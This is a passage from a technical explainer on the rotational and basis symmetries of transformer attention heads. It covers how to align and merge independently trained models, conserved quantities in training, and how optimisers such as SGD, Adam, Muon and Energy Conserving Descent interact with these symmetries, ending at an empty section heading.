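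Researchers can also avoid the problem by explaining one attention score at a time. The distance $\tau$ between two particular tokens is known, so they can put $W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$ into the formula for feature pairs or decompose it into singular vectors. The explanation holds for that distance but may change at others.

Franco and colleagues added RoPE to their toy model and found that singular vectors could still match features, whether or not the desired attention depended on position. Their evidence from a real model with RoPE comes from Pythia, which rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates. The other three quarters have a QK matrix that is the same at every distance, so the result may not carry over to models like LLaMA, which rotate every coordinate. RoPE does not affect the OV matrix, because it does not rotate the values.

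## How can two models be compared despite it?

If we train the same architecture twice from different random starting points, the two runs may learn heads that do the same job. The heads' weights will still look unrelated, because each run ends at a different point on the orbit. Before we subtract or average the weights, we have to align the models by moving one along its orbit until it is as close as possible to the other.

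### What happens without alignment

The query $(3, 1)$ and the key $(2, -1)$ from the first section give a score of 5. A second model that learned the same head in a basis turned by 90 degrees would have the query $(-1, 3)$ and the key $(1, 2)$, which also give a score of 5. Merging the two heads by averaging gives the query $(1, 2)$ and the key $(1.5, 0.5)$, with a score of only 2.5. If the second basis were turned by 180 degrees, the averages would be zero and the merged head would attend to all tokens equally.

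Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, give the general formula. If one model has the weights $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the other has $S W_Q$ and $S^{-\top} W_K$, then averaging the factors gives the QK matrix

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\, W_Q^\top (I + S^\top)(I + S^{-\top})\, W_K ,$$

which generally differs from $W_Q^\top W_K$. If $S$ just multiplies by a positive constant $c$, the scores grow by a factor of $(1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4$. This is 1.125 for $c = 2$ and about 3 for $c = 10$.

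Subtracting one model's weights from the other's doesn't work either. The squared distance between $W_Q$ and its rotated copy $R W_Q$ is $2\|W_Q\|^2 - 2\,\text{tr}(W_Q^\top R W_Q)$. For a random rotation in 64 dimensions, the last term is usually small, so two copies of the same head look about as far apart as two unrelated heads.

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint have less of this problem, because they start in the same basis and usually don't move far from it.

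### Aligning two heads

Heads have no fixed order, so head 3 in one run need not correspond to head 3 in the other. We therefore have to pair up the heads first. To do this without worrying about bases, we can compare invariants. Let $M_i$ be the QK matrix of head $i$ and $N_i$ its OV matrix. The cost of pairing head $i$ of model A with head $j$ of model B is

$$C_{ij} = \|M_i^A - M_j^B\|^2 + \|N_i^A - N_j^B\|^2 .$$

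Twelve heads can be ordered in 479 million ways, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the ordering that minimizes a matching objective in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of heads. Theus et al. and Tran et al. both use this method, with slightly different objectives. To check it, Tran et al. took layers with four heads and ran the rest of the alignment for all 24 orderings. On average, the algorithm's ordering ranked between second and fifth, and it removed at least 95% of the loss that the best ordering could remove.

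Next, we look for the rotation of head space that brings each pair of heads together. For queries and keys, we minimise

$$\|R W_Q^A - W_Q^B\|^2 + \|R W_K^A - W_K^B\|^2 .$$

This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. A rotation doesn't change the norms of $W_Q^A$ and $W_K^A$, so when we expand the squares, only the cross terms depend on $R$. Minimising the distance is the same as maximising

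$$\text{tr}(R^\top Y), \qquad Y = W_Q^B W_Q^{A\top} + W_K^B W_K^{A\top} .$$

$Y$ is a 64 by 64 matrix with a singular value decomposition $Y = E \Sigma F^\top$. The trace then equals $\text{tr}(F^\top R^\top E\, \Sigma)$, which is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the matrix $F^\top R^\top E$. This matrix is itself a rotation, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when the matrix is the identity, which gives

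$$R = E F^\top .$$

In the two-dimensional example,

$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 13 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the formula recovers the quarter turn exactly.

For values and outputs, we minimise $\|R W_V^A - W_V^B\|^2 + \|W_O^A R^\top - W_O^B\|^2$. The solution has the same form, with $Y = W_V^B W_V^{A\top} + W_O^{B\top} W_O^A$. We again treat query, key and value biases as extra columns of the weight matrices.

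There is no such formula for the full group of invertible changes, because stretches and shears don't preserve norms. Tran and colleagues start from the Procrustes solution and improve it by gradient descent. With RoPE, only one angle and one scale per plane are free. A simple formula gives the best angle for a given scale, so they only need to search numerically for the scale.

Rotations alone should usually come close, because weight decay pushes heads towards versions that differ only by a rotation.

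So far we have assumed that both models use the same basis for the residual stream, but independently trained models don't. Theus and colleagues therefore estimate one more rotation, shared by all layers, by solving a Procrustes problem for all the weights that read from or write to the stream. The best rotation depends on the order of the heads and MLP neurons, and the best order depends on the rotation, so they repeat the steps. For small image classifiers, the procedure converged after five rounds.

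### Merging models

Zhang and colleagues used Procrustes alignment to merge models. They fine-tuned the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa on several datasets for classifying emotions and for recognising names in text. They merged the fine-tuned models in three ways: simple averaging, Fisher merging (which gives more weight to parameters that matter more for a model's predictions), and RegMean (which is designed to preserve the outputs of each linear layer). They paired heads by number, which is reasonable for models from the same checkpoint.

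The largest gain was for DeBERTa on name recognition in a dataset the models had not trained on, where alignment raised the F1 score of simple averaging from 10.80 to 23.30. But in 11 of the 18 comparisons, alignment changed the score by no more than 0.03 points. For RoBERTa, only one of nine comparisons showed a larger change. We should expect such small changes if fine-tuning barely rotates the heads. I would not put much weight on the RegMean figures, because the scores before alignment are identical to those for simple averaging in all six columns of the results, which is odd for two different methods.

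They also merged two vision transformers (ViTs), which process images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, alignment raised the accuracy of simple averaging from 7.60% to 10.22%, and the latter is about the accuracy of random guessing. It raised the best merging method's accuracy from 32.08% to 32.50%.

The paper's comparison with permutation-only matching measures only the distance between the weights. Rotation brought the two ViTs closer together than two earlier methods that reorder units, which is not surprising because every reordering of head-space coordinates is also a rotation. The comparison doesn't show how much better the merged models perform than they would with permutations alone.

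Alignment is at least cheap. It took under four seconds per pair of models, compared with 51 minutes to fine-tune RoBERTa on one dataset.

### The straight line between two models

Merging takes one point between two models, usually the midpoint. We can also look at the whole line $\lambda \theta_A + (1 - \lambda)\theta_B$, where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two original losses:

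$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \left[ L(\lambda \theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda) L(\theta_B) \right] .$$

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Theus and colleagues measured barriers between independently trained ViTs and between two small six-layer GPT-2-style models.

| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
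|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, rotating the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Matching weights uses the procedure described above, without the rotations inside heads, and needs no data. Learned matching starts from the alignment this produces and trains it further. It picks a point near the middle of the line, computes the ordinary training loss there, and adjusts the alignment to lower that loss. Each adjustment preserves the functions of the two original models.

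In the last two rows, rotations do better than reorderings, but this result concerns the residual stream, not head space. Learning barely changed the order of the heads and MLP neurons. The improvement came mainly from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream.

Tran and colleagues tested alignment in head space. They took trained models, reset the first attention layer to random weights, and retrained that layer several times with everything else frozen. The frozen parts keep the residual stream in the same basis, so only the heads need aligning. With ViT and BERT models on four datasets, matching the heads but not their bases left 62–91% of the original loss barrier. Adding the Procrustes rotation reduced this to 10–16%, and gradient descent over the remaining changes of basis reduced it to 7–12%. Most of the barrier therefore came from rotation, and a small part came from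 stretches and shears.

Retraining more of the model gave worse results. The next table shows how well the merged models performed. Lower scores are better for the two text datasets, and higher scores are better for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Retrained part | WikiText-103, loss | One Billion Word, loss | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 3.73 | 1.01 | 84.2% |
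| All attention layers | 3.75 | 1.05 | 70.7% |
| Full model | 5.18 | 4.18 | 29.8% |

Tran and colleagues suggest that larger datasets and models make the loss landscape too complex for linear connectivity, but note that failing to find a good alignment doesn't prove that none exists. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, give a reason to doubt this explanation. They learn the rotation of the residual stream together with the changes of basis inside heads, and transform both models instead of just one. They report barriers near zero on WikiText for language models with 160 million parameters, and small ones for models with billions. An ImageNet classifier stayed above 69% accuracy along the whole line between the two models. Size alone is therefore probably not the obstacle. The procedure that failed on full models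 used no data and did not rotate the residual stream, and either could explain the difference in results.

Position encoding seems to matter less than Tran and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they say that connectivity depends crucially on it. In the experiments on the first attention layer, the share of the barrier left after full alignment was similar for both encodings. On CIFAR-10, 8.7% remained with absolute position encodings and 9.2% with RoPE. On film reviews, the figures were 10.3% and 11.1%. RoPE allows far fewer changes of basis, which leaves fewer ways to align two heads but also less misalignment to undo. The planes of two RoPE heads already correspond, because each plane has a fixed frequency.

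### Averaging the factors or the products

Theus and colleagues treat the QK and OV matrices as canonical, so they don't align head space. Tran and colleagues object that this overlooks part of the symmetry. Which group is right depends on what we average.

If we average the four weight matrices, we have to align the head spaces first, as the quarter-turn example shows, but the result fits the original architecture. If we average the QK and OV matrices instead, the choice of basis makes no difference, so two copies of the same head always average to that head. However, the average of two different rank-64 matrices can have rank 128, which is more than a 64-dimensional head can hold. We then have to discard the smallest singular values or widen the head. Maurya and colleagues, who merge these matrices, find that moderately wider heads improve the merged model with little overhead, although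 their method also beats strong alternatives at the original width.

With RoPE, we would have to average the separate matrices for each plane, not just $W_Q^\top W_K$.

The two kinds of average are closely related. Write $\Delta_Q = W_Q^A - W_Q^B$ and $\Delta_K = W_K^A - W_K^B$ for the differences between the factors. Then

$$\text{average of the products} - \text{product of the averages} = \tfrac{1}{4}\, \Delta_Q^\top \Delta_K .$$

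In the example, the differences are $(4, -2)$ and $(1, -3)$. Their dot product is 10, and a quarter of that is the missing 2.5. The Procrustes step minimises $\|\Delta_Q\|^2 + \|\Delta_K\|^2$, and the norm of the gap is at most one eighth of this sum. So if two heads are nearly the same after alignment, the choice of average makes little difference.

Theus and colleagues define their interpolation over a model's parameters but don't specify whether, for attention, these are the factors or their products, the QK and OV matrices. Barriers of zero would be surprising if they had averaged unaligned factors. If they averaged the products, their path is straight in the space of those products but not in the space of weights, and the interpolated models may need wider heads than the originals.

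### What a good alignment tells us

If two independently trained heads nearly coincide after alignment, both runs have learned nearly the same function for that head. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence of this, because two models can reach it in different ways. But the Procrustes formula returns a rotation for any two heads, even unrelated ones. For two heads of GPT-2's size with random weights, the best rotation lowers the squared distance between them by about 17%, so an alignment is evidence of similarity only if it lowers the distance by clearly more than that.

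A low barrier is less direct evidence, particularly after learned matching, which trains the midpoint to have a low loss. A residual-stream rotation has almost 300,000 free parameters in a model as wide as GPT-2, so the low barrier could come partly from this training and not from structure that the two runs already shared. But training doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Theus and colleagues started learned matching without first matching the weights, a barrier remained even after 15 epochs, whereas with weight matching it disappeared within one or two.

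We can't learn what a direction in head space means from alignment alone. If we rotate both aligned heads by the same rotation, the distance between them stays the same, so every basis gives an equally good alignment. We can learn that the 12th coordinate in one model corresponds to a certain mixture of coordinates in the other, but not whether either represents anything in particular. If we have already explained a direction in one model by other means, though, we can use the alignment to work out where to look for it in the other.

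## Does the redundancy slow training?

The gradient never points along the orbit, where the loss stays the same. Ordinary gradient descent therefore spends no part of its updates moving along the orbit, although François and Ravera suggest that training may do so. Their suggestion sounds plausible because the orbit of GPT-2's attention heads has 1,179,648 dimensions. The redundancy can still affect training, but only indirectly, and the effect depends on the optimiser.

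### The gradient has no component along the orbit

*Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) gives a short proof that the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. Suppose we rotate a head gradually, so that its weights $\theta(t)$ move along the orbit. The loss stays constant, so its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative is $\nabla L \cdot \theta'(t)$. Since $\theta'(t)$ points along the orbit, the gradient $\nabla L$ is perpendicular to it.

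We can check this with the query $(3, 1)$ and the key $(2, -1)$. A small counterclockwise rotation moves them in the directions $(-1, 3)$ and $(1, 2)$. The gradient of the score is $(2, -1)$ for the query and $(3, 1)$ for the key. The dot product of the rotation direction and the gradient is $-5$ for the query and $5$ for the key, so the two cancel. A gradient step that raises the score turns the query clockwise and the key counterclockwise, which brings them closer together but does not rotate the pair as a whole.

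In a small attention model, Guerrero found that the joint rotation made up only $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$ of the gradient, which is rounding error. With random matrices in place of the gradient, the fraction was 0.35. Only the joint rotation is redundant. In an image classifier with constrained query and key weights, separate rotations of the queries and keys made up 23.8% of the gradient, and an optimiser that removed them would discard useful information.

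The symmetry holds for every input, so the proof also applies to the loss on each small batch of training examples. The noise from using batches doesn't push the weights along the orbit either.

### What gradient descent conserves

The redundancy can still matter because gradient descent stays at whatever kind of point on the orbit it started from. Let $Z$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the QK matrix. By the chain rule, the gradients for the query and key weights are $W_K Z^\top$ and $W_Q Z$. If we write $X = W_K Z^\top W_Q^\top$, then

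$$(\nabla_{W_Q} L)\, W_Q^\top = X, \qquad (\nabla_{W_K} L)\, W_K^\top = X^\top .$$

In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, each matrix changes at a rate of minus its gradient. So

$$\frac{d}{dt} W_Q W_Q^\top = -(X + X^\top) = \frac{d}{dt} W_K W_K^\top ,$$

and the difference $D = W_Q W_Q^\top - W_K W_K^\top$ stays constant throughout training. The same argument shows that $W_V W_V^\top - W_O^\top W_O$ stays constant. The trace of $D$ is $\|W_Q\|^2 - \|W_K\|^2$, the imbalance between the two norms that Kim tracked during fine-tuning.

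$D$ is a symmetric 64 by 64 matrix, so it contains 2,080 independent numbers, one for each dimension of stretches and shears. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) describes all the conserved quantities of a single attention layer. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that the $D$ matrices give the complete set for layers with several heads. With grouped-query attention, we sum $W_Q W_Q^\top$ over the query heads that share a key head.

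Rotations add no conserved quantities of this kind. A function of the weights stays constant under gradient flow if its gradient always points along the orbit. Such functions exist for stretches and shears, and the entries of $D$ are examples. But a rotation moves the weights around a circle, and no function can increase all the way around a circle and return to its starting value.

The one-dimensional head with loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 6)^2$ shows how $D = a^2 - b^2$ can affect the speed of training. If both weights start positive, gradient flow ends at $(6, 1)$ when $D$ starts at 35, and at about $(2.45, 2.45)$ when $D$ starts at 0. The sharpness at these points is 37 and 12 respectively. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpness, so the balanced head can use a learning rate about three times larger. Since a model normally uses one learning rate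 for all its heads, a badly balanced head could slow down the others. But Kim found that public checkpoints are close to balance, so the effect is probably small in practice.

Real training takes finite steps, and each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $D$ by $\eta^2$ times the difference between $(\nabla_{W_Q} L)(\nabla_{W_Q} L)^\top$ and the corresponding matrix for the keys. These small changes can add up. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a six-layer language model on Shakespeare's text for 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent, without weight decay. As a control, they tracked the sum $W_Q W_Q^\top + W_K W_K^\top$, which is not conserved. In many heads, the difference $D$ drifted less than the sum, particularly for queries and keys. For values and outputs in two of the layers, it did so only for the first 5,000 steps.

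Large steps can even improve the balance. Neural networks often train at the edge of stability, where the sharpness has risen to about $2/\eta$ and the weights oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) studied this regime in small models in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, and show that the oscillations in the one-dimensional head push $a^2 - b^2$ towards zero, but only while they last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the head can only settle where the sharpness is at most 20, so $|a^2 - b^2|$ is at most 16. An initial imbalance of 35 would have to shrink by more than half, but it need not disappear.

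The analysis also covers products of two matrices, but not attention. If the weights oscillate along a single direction, only one combination of the entries of $D$ changes at any moment. A head with 2,080 such entries could therefore stay unbalanced in most respects.

### How weight decay chooses a point on the orbit

Weight decay removes the imbalance more thoroughly. It adds $-\lambda W_Q$ to the rate of change of $W_Q$ and $-\lambda W_K$ to that of $W_K$, where $\lambda$ is its strength. The contributions from the loss still cancel, which leaves

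$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\lambda D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D(t) = e^{-2\lambda t} D(0) .$$

For example, 10,000 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.03 and $\lambda = 0.01$ reduce every entry of $D$ to about 0.25% of its initial value.

When $D$ reaches zero, the head has the smallest sum of squares of any point in its orbit. If we stretch or shear the head slightly by replacing $W_Q$ with $(I + \varepsilon A) W_Q$, with $\varepsilon$ small and $A$ symmetric, and make the compensating change to $W_K$, the sum of squares changes by $2\varepsilon\, \text{tr}(A D)$ to first order, which is zero for every $A$ when $D = 0$.

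Weight decay removes the freedom to stretch and shear but leaves all the rotations, because they don't change the sum of the squared weights. With small steps and no momentum, gradient descent does not move along these rotations, so they cannot slow it down.

These results are for gradient descent. AdamW also applies weight decay, but it rescales the gradients, so they do not cancel in the same way. Silverstein and colleagues used no weight decay in their main runs with AdamW, SGD with momentum or ECD, so nothing in those runs actively removed stretches and shears.

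### Momentum and angular momentum

An optimiser with momentum can keep rotating a head even though the gradient never pushes it in the direction of rotation, much as a planet keeps circling the sun even though gravity only pulls it inwards.

This way of studying training comes from earlier work on symmetry. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) used symmetries to derive how certain combinations of weights change during training, including the effects of momentum, weight decay, noise and finite steps. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (Tanaka and Kunin, 2021) treated training as a mechanical system in which the learning rule supplies the kinetic energy and the loss is the potential energy. By Noether's theorem, if such a system has no friction, each of its continuous symmetries has a conserved quantity, which for rotations is angular momentum.

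Let $V_Q$ and $V_K$ be the velocities of the query and key weights. For a particle of constant mass, the head's angular momentum is proportional to

$$J = V_Q W_Q^\top - W_Q V_Q^\top + V_K W_K^\top - W_K V_K^\top .$$

This is an antisymmetric matrix with 2,016 independent entries, one for each pair of head-space axes. Without friction, the velocities change at a rate proportional to minus the gradients. Using the matrix $X$ from above, we find that $J$ changes at a rate proportional to

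$$-(X - X^\top) - (X^\top - X) = 0 .$$

The loss turns the queries and keys by opposite amounts, so their total angular momentum stays constant. Values and outputs have their own angular momentum, and counting both, GPT-2 has 580,608 conserved numbers. A model with RoPE has only 32 per head on the query-key side.

SGD with momentum does have friction, and friction slows rotation down like any other motion. A typical version updates the weights by

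$$V_{t+1} = \mu V_t - \eta \nabla L, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t + V_{t+1} ,$$

where $\mu$ is usually about 0.9 or 0.95. Putting this into the formula for $J$ gives $J_{t+1} = \mu J_t$. This is exact for any learning rate and any sequence of batches. A run that starts at rest has $J = 0$ and keeps it, apart from rounding errors. If a run starts with some rotation and $\mu = 0.95$, only 0.6% of it is left after 100 steps.

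Silverstein and colleagues nevertheless include SGD with momentum among the optimisers that conserve angular momentum. Their equations represent friction with a factor that grows exponentially with time, and the conserved momentum is the velocity multiplied by this factor. The velocity shrinks as fast as the factor grows, so the product stays constant even as the rotation dies out.

### How Energy Conserving Descent works

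Rotation could be more of a problem for Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), because it has no friction. *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (De Luca and Silverstein, 2022) introduced ECD as an alternative to momentum methods, which lose energy to friction. ECD needs less memory than Adam because it stores only a position and a momentum for each weight, while Adam also stores an average of squared gradients. But earlier work had found that ECD trained transformers less well than adaptive optimisers, and Silverstein and colleagues set out to explain why.

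In its simplest form, ECD works as follows:

1. Treat the model's weights as the position of a particle whose mass depends on the loss $F$. The mass is $m = (F - F_0)^{-p}$, where $F_0$ is a guess at the lowest loss the model can reach and $p$ is a positive number.
2. Start the particle moving in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, with energy $E = \frac{1}{2} m v^2$.
3. Keep this energy constant. As the loss falls, the mass grows, so the speed $v = \sqrt{2E}\,(F - F_0)^{p/2}$ must fall. With $p = 2$, halving the excess loss $F - F_0$ halves the speed.
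4. At every moment, change the momentum at the rate $-pE\, \nabla F / (F - F_0)$, which turns the particle downhill.

The particle never stops, but it spends most of its time where the loss is low. If its motion is chaotic enough to mix thoroughly, the probability of finding it at a given point is proportional to

$$(F - F_0)^{-pN/2} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. A larger $p$ concentrates the particle more strongly at low losses. Because the method relies on mixing, De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, added rotations of the momentum to make the motion more chaotic.

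Silverstein and colleagues used a different version in their experiments, which De Luca, Nachman and colleagues (2025) described in *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference*. In this version, the particle moves at a constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. The momentum still grows as the loss falls, which makes the particle harder to turn. The formula for the probability is the same. An optional setting, the chaos parameter, turns the velocity by a small random amount at each step.

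### Could rotation hold ECD back?

Silverstein and colleagues give two reasons why it could. One is that rotation uses up energy. Since the total is fixed, a particle that circles along the orbit has less speed left for directions that lower the loss. They write the energy roughly as

$$E \sim \frac{m}{2}\, v_\perp^2 + \frac{J^2}{2 m r^2} ,$$

where $v_\perp$ is the speed in directions that can change the function, $J$ is now the full angular momentum, including the mass, and $r$ is the size of the weights.

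They illustrate the problem with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss $(x^2 + y^2 - 1 + z)^2$, where $z$ is a small random number that simulates minibatch noise. Without the noise, the loss depends only on the distance from the origin and is zero on a circle of radius 1. SGD with momentum, starting from rest, moves straight towards this circle. ECD with a large chaos parameter picks up angular momentum and circles the origin, which interferes with its descent.

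The picture shows that rotation can be a problem but exaggerates the likely size of the problem. Silverstein and colleagues deliberately set the chaos parameter too high, and one of the picture's two dimensions is a rotation, whereas rotations make up about 0.5% of the dimensions in GPT-2. A velocity pointing in a random direction would on average have 0.5% of its energy in rotation, which leaves 99.8% of its speed for everything else. Rotation would have to take three quarters of the energy to halve the speed left for everything else.

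Within a single head, rotations have a larger share. They account for 2,016 of the 98,304 dimensions of the head's value and output weights, so the rotational component of a random velocity would have about 14% of the velocity's full length, and the remaining component would have 99%. These percentages are a useful baseline for the rotation that Silverstein and colleagues measured in their own ECD runs.

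Conservation of angular momentum also weakens the energy argument. The second term in the formula above has the mass in its denominator. If $J$ and $r$ stay constant while the loss falls, the mass grows and the share of energy in rotation shrinks. With the settings Silverstein and colleagues used, $p = 100$ and $F_0 = 2$, the rotational speed falls by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, relative to the total speed each time the excess loss halves, so rotation could persist only if something kept adding to it.

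Batch gradients can't do this because they have no component along the orbit. In the toy example, $z$ changes the size of the circle but never pushes the particle along it. Silverstein and colleagues start ECD in the direction of the gradient, so it begins with zero angular momentum. They say rotation could come from the random turns produced by the chaos parameter or from accumulated numerical errors. The chaos parameter was zero in their main runs, which leaves only numerical errors.

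Their other reason is that conserved quantities limit exploration. The formula for the probability holds only if the particle can move over the whole surface of constant energy, but every conserved quantity confines it to a smaller part of that surface. GPT-2's heads have 580,608 such quantities. Silverstein and colleagues argue that these constraints suppress chaotic mixing, so ECD might not find the low-loss regions as the theory predicts. Adding random turns would involve a trade-off, because they would improve the mixing but also create angular momentum.

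It's less clear that this confinement affects what the model learns. A run with zero angular momentum can still reach every function, because rotating a head never changes what it computes. If the particle mixes well among different functions, removing 580,608 dimensions from its momentum reduces the exponent in the probability formula by only about 0.5%. Motion can also be chaotic when angular momentum is conserved, as in the standard example of three bodies moving under each other's gravity. The conserved quantities might still slow the mixing, but Silverstein and colleagues' argument is qualitative and doesn't include an estimate of how much.

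### Which optimisers respect rotations?

If we rotate a head's initial weights, an equivariant optimiser produces the same training run in rotated form, so the model computes the same function at every step as it would have without the rotation. The table shows whether some common optimisers are equivariant.

| Optimiser | Equivariant under head rotations? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | yes | The gradient rotates with the weights, and momentum is a weighted sum of gradients |
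| ECD without random turns | yes | It uses only the loss, the gradient, and lengths and angles |
| Muon | yes | Orthogonalising a rotated matrix gives the rotated result |
| Shampoo and SOAP | at least approximately | They compute their axes from past gradients, which rotate with the weights |
| Adam and AdamW | no | They rescale each coordinate separately |

Muon replaces all the singular values of the accumulated gradient matrix, $U \Sigma V^\top$, with 1, which gives $U V^\top$. If we rotate the matrix by $R$, Muon's output becomes $R U V^\top$, as Shirodkar points out. Shampoo rescales gradients along axes it computes from past gradients, and SOAP runs Adam in those axes.

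Adam divides each coordinate of the accumulated gradient by the square root of an average of its squares. Squaring the coordinates and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. On the first step, the average contains only the current gradient, so the division leaves just the sign of each coordinate and Adam moves every weight by the same amount.

As an example, we take one step to raise the score between the query $(3, 1)$ and the key $(2, -1)$. We do this first in the original basis and then after rotating both vectors by 45 degrees, which gives about $(1.41, 2.83)$ and $(2.12, 0.71)$. To compare the steps, we rotate the updated vectors from the second case back to the original basis. The learning rate is 0.05 for SGD and 0.1 for Adam.

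| Optimiser | Basis | Change in query | Change in key | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | original | (0.10, −0.05) | (0.15, 0.05) | 5.76 |
| SGD | rotated | (0.10, −0.05) | (0.15, 0.05) | 5.76 |
| Adam | original | (0.10, −0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) | 5.70 |
| Adam | rotated | (0.14, 0.00) | (0.14, 0.00) | 5.73 |

Suppose two versions of an attention head differ only by a rotation of their query and key weights, so they compute the same function. An SGD step changes that function in the same way for both versions, but an Adam step changes it differently for each, so they compute different functions after one update.

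Guerrero tested this over 15 steps on a small problem whose solution should not depend on the choice of axes. With Adam, the weights from the rotated run differed from the rotated weights of the original run by as much as 1.8, about the size of the weights. With a version of SGD, the difference was $1.6 \times 10^{-15}$. The test rotated the basis of the residual stream, not head space, but the cause is the same.

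An equivariant optimiser can still move along the orbit. In the example, Muon would scale the query and key gradients to length 1 separately. The rotations of the query and key then no longer cancel, and in every basis about 12% of the length of Muon's step is a joint rotation. For Adam, this share is 13% in the original basis and zero in the rotated one. So François and Ravera's concern about wasted updates does apply to optimisers that rescale gradients.

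But the waste is small. In both cases, more than 99% of the step's length remains after we remove the rotation. If we also remove stretches and shears, an update to a GPT-2 head in a random direction would lose about 2% of its length, because the orbit with these included takes up 4,096 of the 98,304 dimensions of the query and key weights.

Shirodkar measured movement along an orbit of a different symmetry, in which adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix shifts all logits equally. In a one-layer model, SGD kept this redundant part of the weights at its initial value, while AdamW changed it by a factor of 1.19 over 8,000 steps. When a modified Adam prevented the drift, the rest of the weights came out the same, which suggests the movement did no harm.

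### Comparing optimisers on the standard architecture

Silverstein and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 500 million tokens. Without symmetry breaking, the best validation losses from two random seeds were 3.38 for AdamW, 3.49 for SOAP, 3.84 for SGD with momentum and 3.93 for ECD.

SOAP also respects rotations, but it came much closer to AdamW than to SGD or ECD, which suggests that respecting rotations is not a serious handicap. SOAP and AdamW both rescale gradients, and this is a more likely reason for their lead than how they treat rotations.

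SGD with momentum also helps us judge the energy argument. It started from rest, and so with no angular momentum, and reached 3.85. This was 0.47 worse than AdamW, while ECD was 0.55 worse, so a simple optimiser had most of ECD's disadvantage even without rotation. ECD and SGD differ in other ways, so this doesn't show how ECD would perform without rotation, but it gives us little reason to blame rotation for most of the gap between ECD and AdamW.

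Silverstein and colleagues also gave SGD an initial velocity to find out whether angular momentum would hurt it. The loss was 3.84, almost the same as from rest. This is what we should expect whether or not persistent rotation is harmful, because friction removes the initial rotation within a few hundred steps and the run had about 122,000. (They used Nesterov momentum, a variant for which the decay formula above holds only approximately.)

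The chaos parameter is a more relevant comparison because it keeps adding rotation to ECD throughout training. Silverstein and colleagues tried setting it to 0.1 instead of zero and report that this did not significantly affect the results.

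## What happens when random biases break the symmetry?

If rotational symmetry holds ECD back, removing it should help. Silverstein and colleagues tested this by adding random vectors to the queries and values during training. In their main experiment, ECD's validation loss fell from 3.93 to 3.35, a large improvement. But it fell just as far with learned biases, which keep the symmetry, and it barely fell when the MLP layers used GPT-2's usual activation function. I think the improvement is real, but broken symmetry is probably not its main cause.

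### The protocol

For every training batch, each head goes through these steps:

1. Draw a query bias $b_Q$ with 64 independent, normally distributed coordinates. Each has mean 0.5, and the standard deviation rises linearly from 0.05 for the first coordinate to 0.15 for the last.
2. Draw a value bias $b_V$ whose coordinates all have the same mean (0 or 0.5, depending on the experiment) and the same standard deviation (0.02 or 0.05, depending on the optimiser).
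3. Compute $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$, $k_i = W_K x_i$ and $v_i = W_V x_i + b_V$, with the same two biases for every token in the batch.
4. Compute attention as usual, then update the weights but not the biases.

At inference, the head replaces each bias with its mean.

The mean query bias has length 4 and points along the diagonal of head space. The random part typically has length 0.83, so the bias's direction varies around the diagonal by about 12 degrees from batch to batch. A value bias with mean zero is much shorter, typically 0.16 or 0.4.

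The query bias adds a second term to the score (again before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$):

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top k_j + b_Q^\top k_j , \qquad \text{where } k_j = W_K x_j .$$

This term depends on token $j$ but not on token $i$, so it raises or lowers token $j$'s attention score for every token that can attend to it.

A key bias would have no effect here. These models don't use RoPE, so the bias would add the same amount to all the scores for query token $i$, and the softmax would cancel it.

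Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked this on trained models. They replaced all the key biases of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy stayed at 96.44%. Randomizing the query biases in the same way reduced accuracy to 70.07%, and randomizing the value biases reduced it to 49.08%, no better than guessing. Because key biases can't affect the output, they can't break the symmetry.

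The value bias does affect the output, but only by adding the constant vector $W_O b_V$.

### Which rotations survive?

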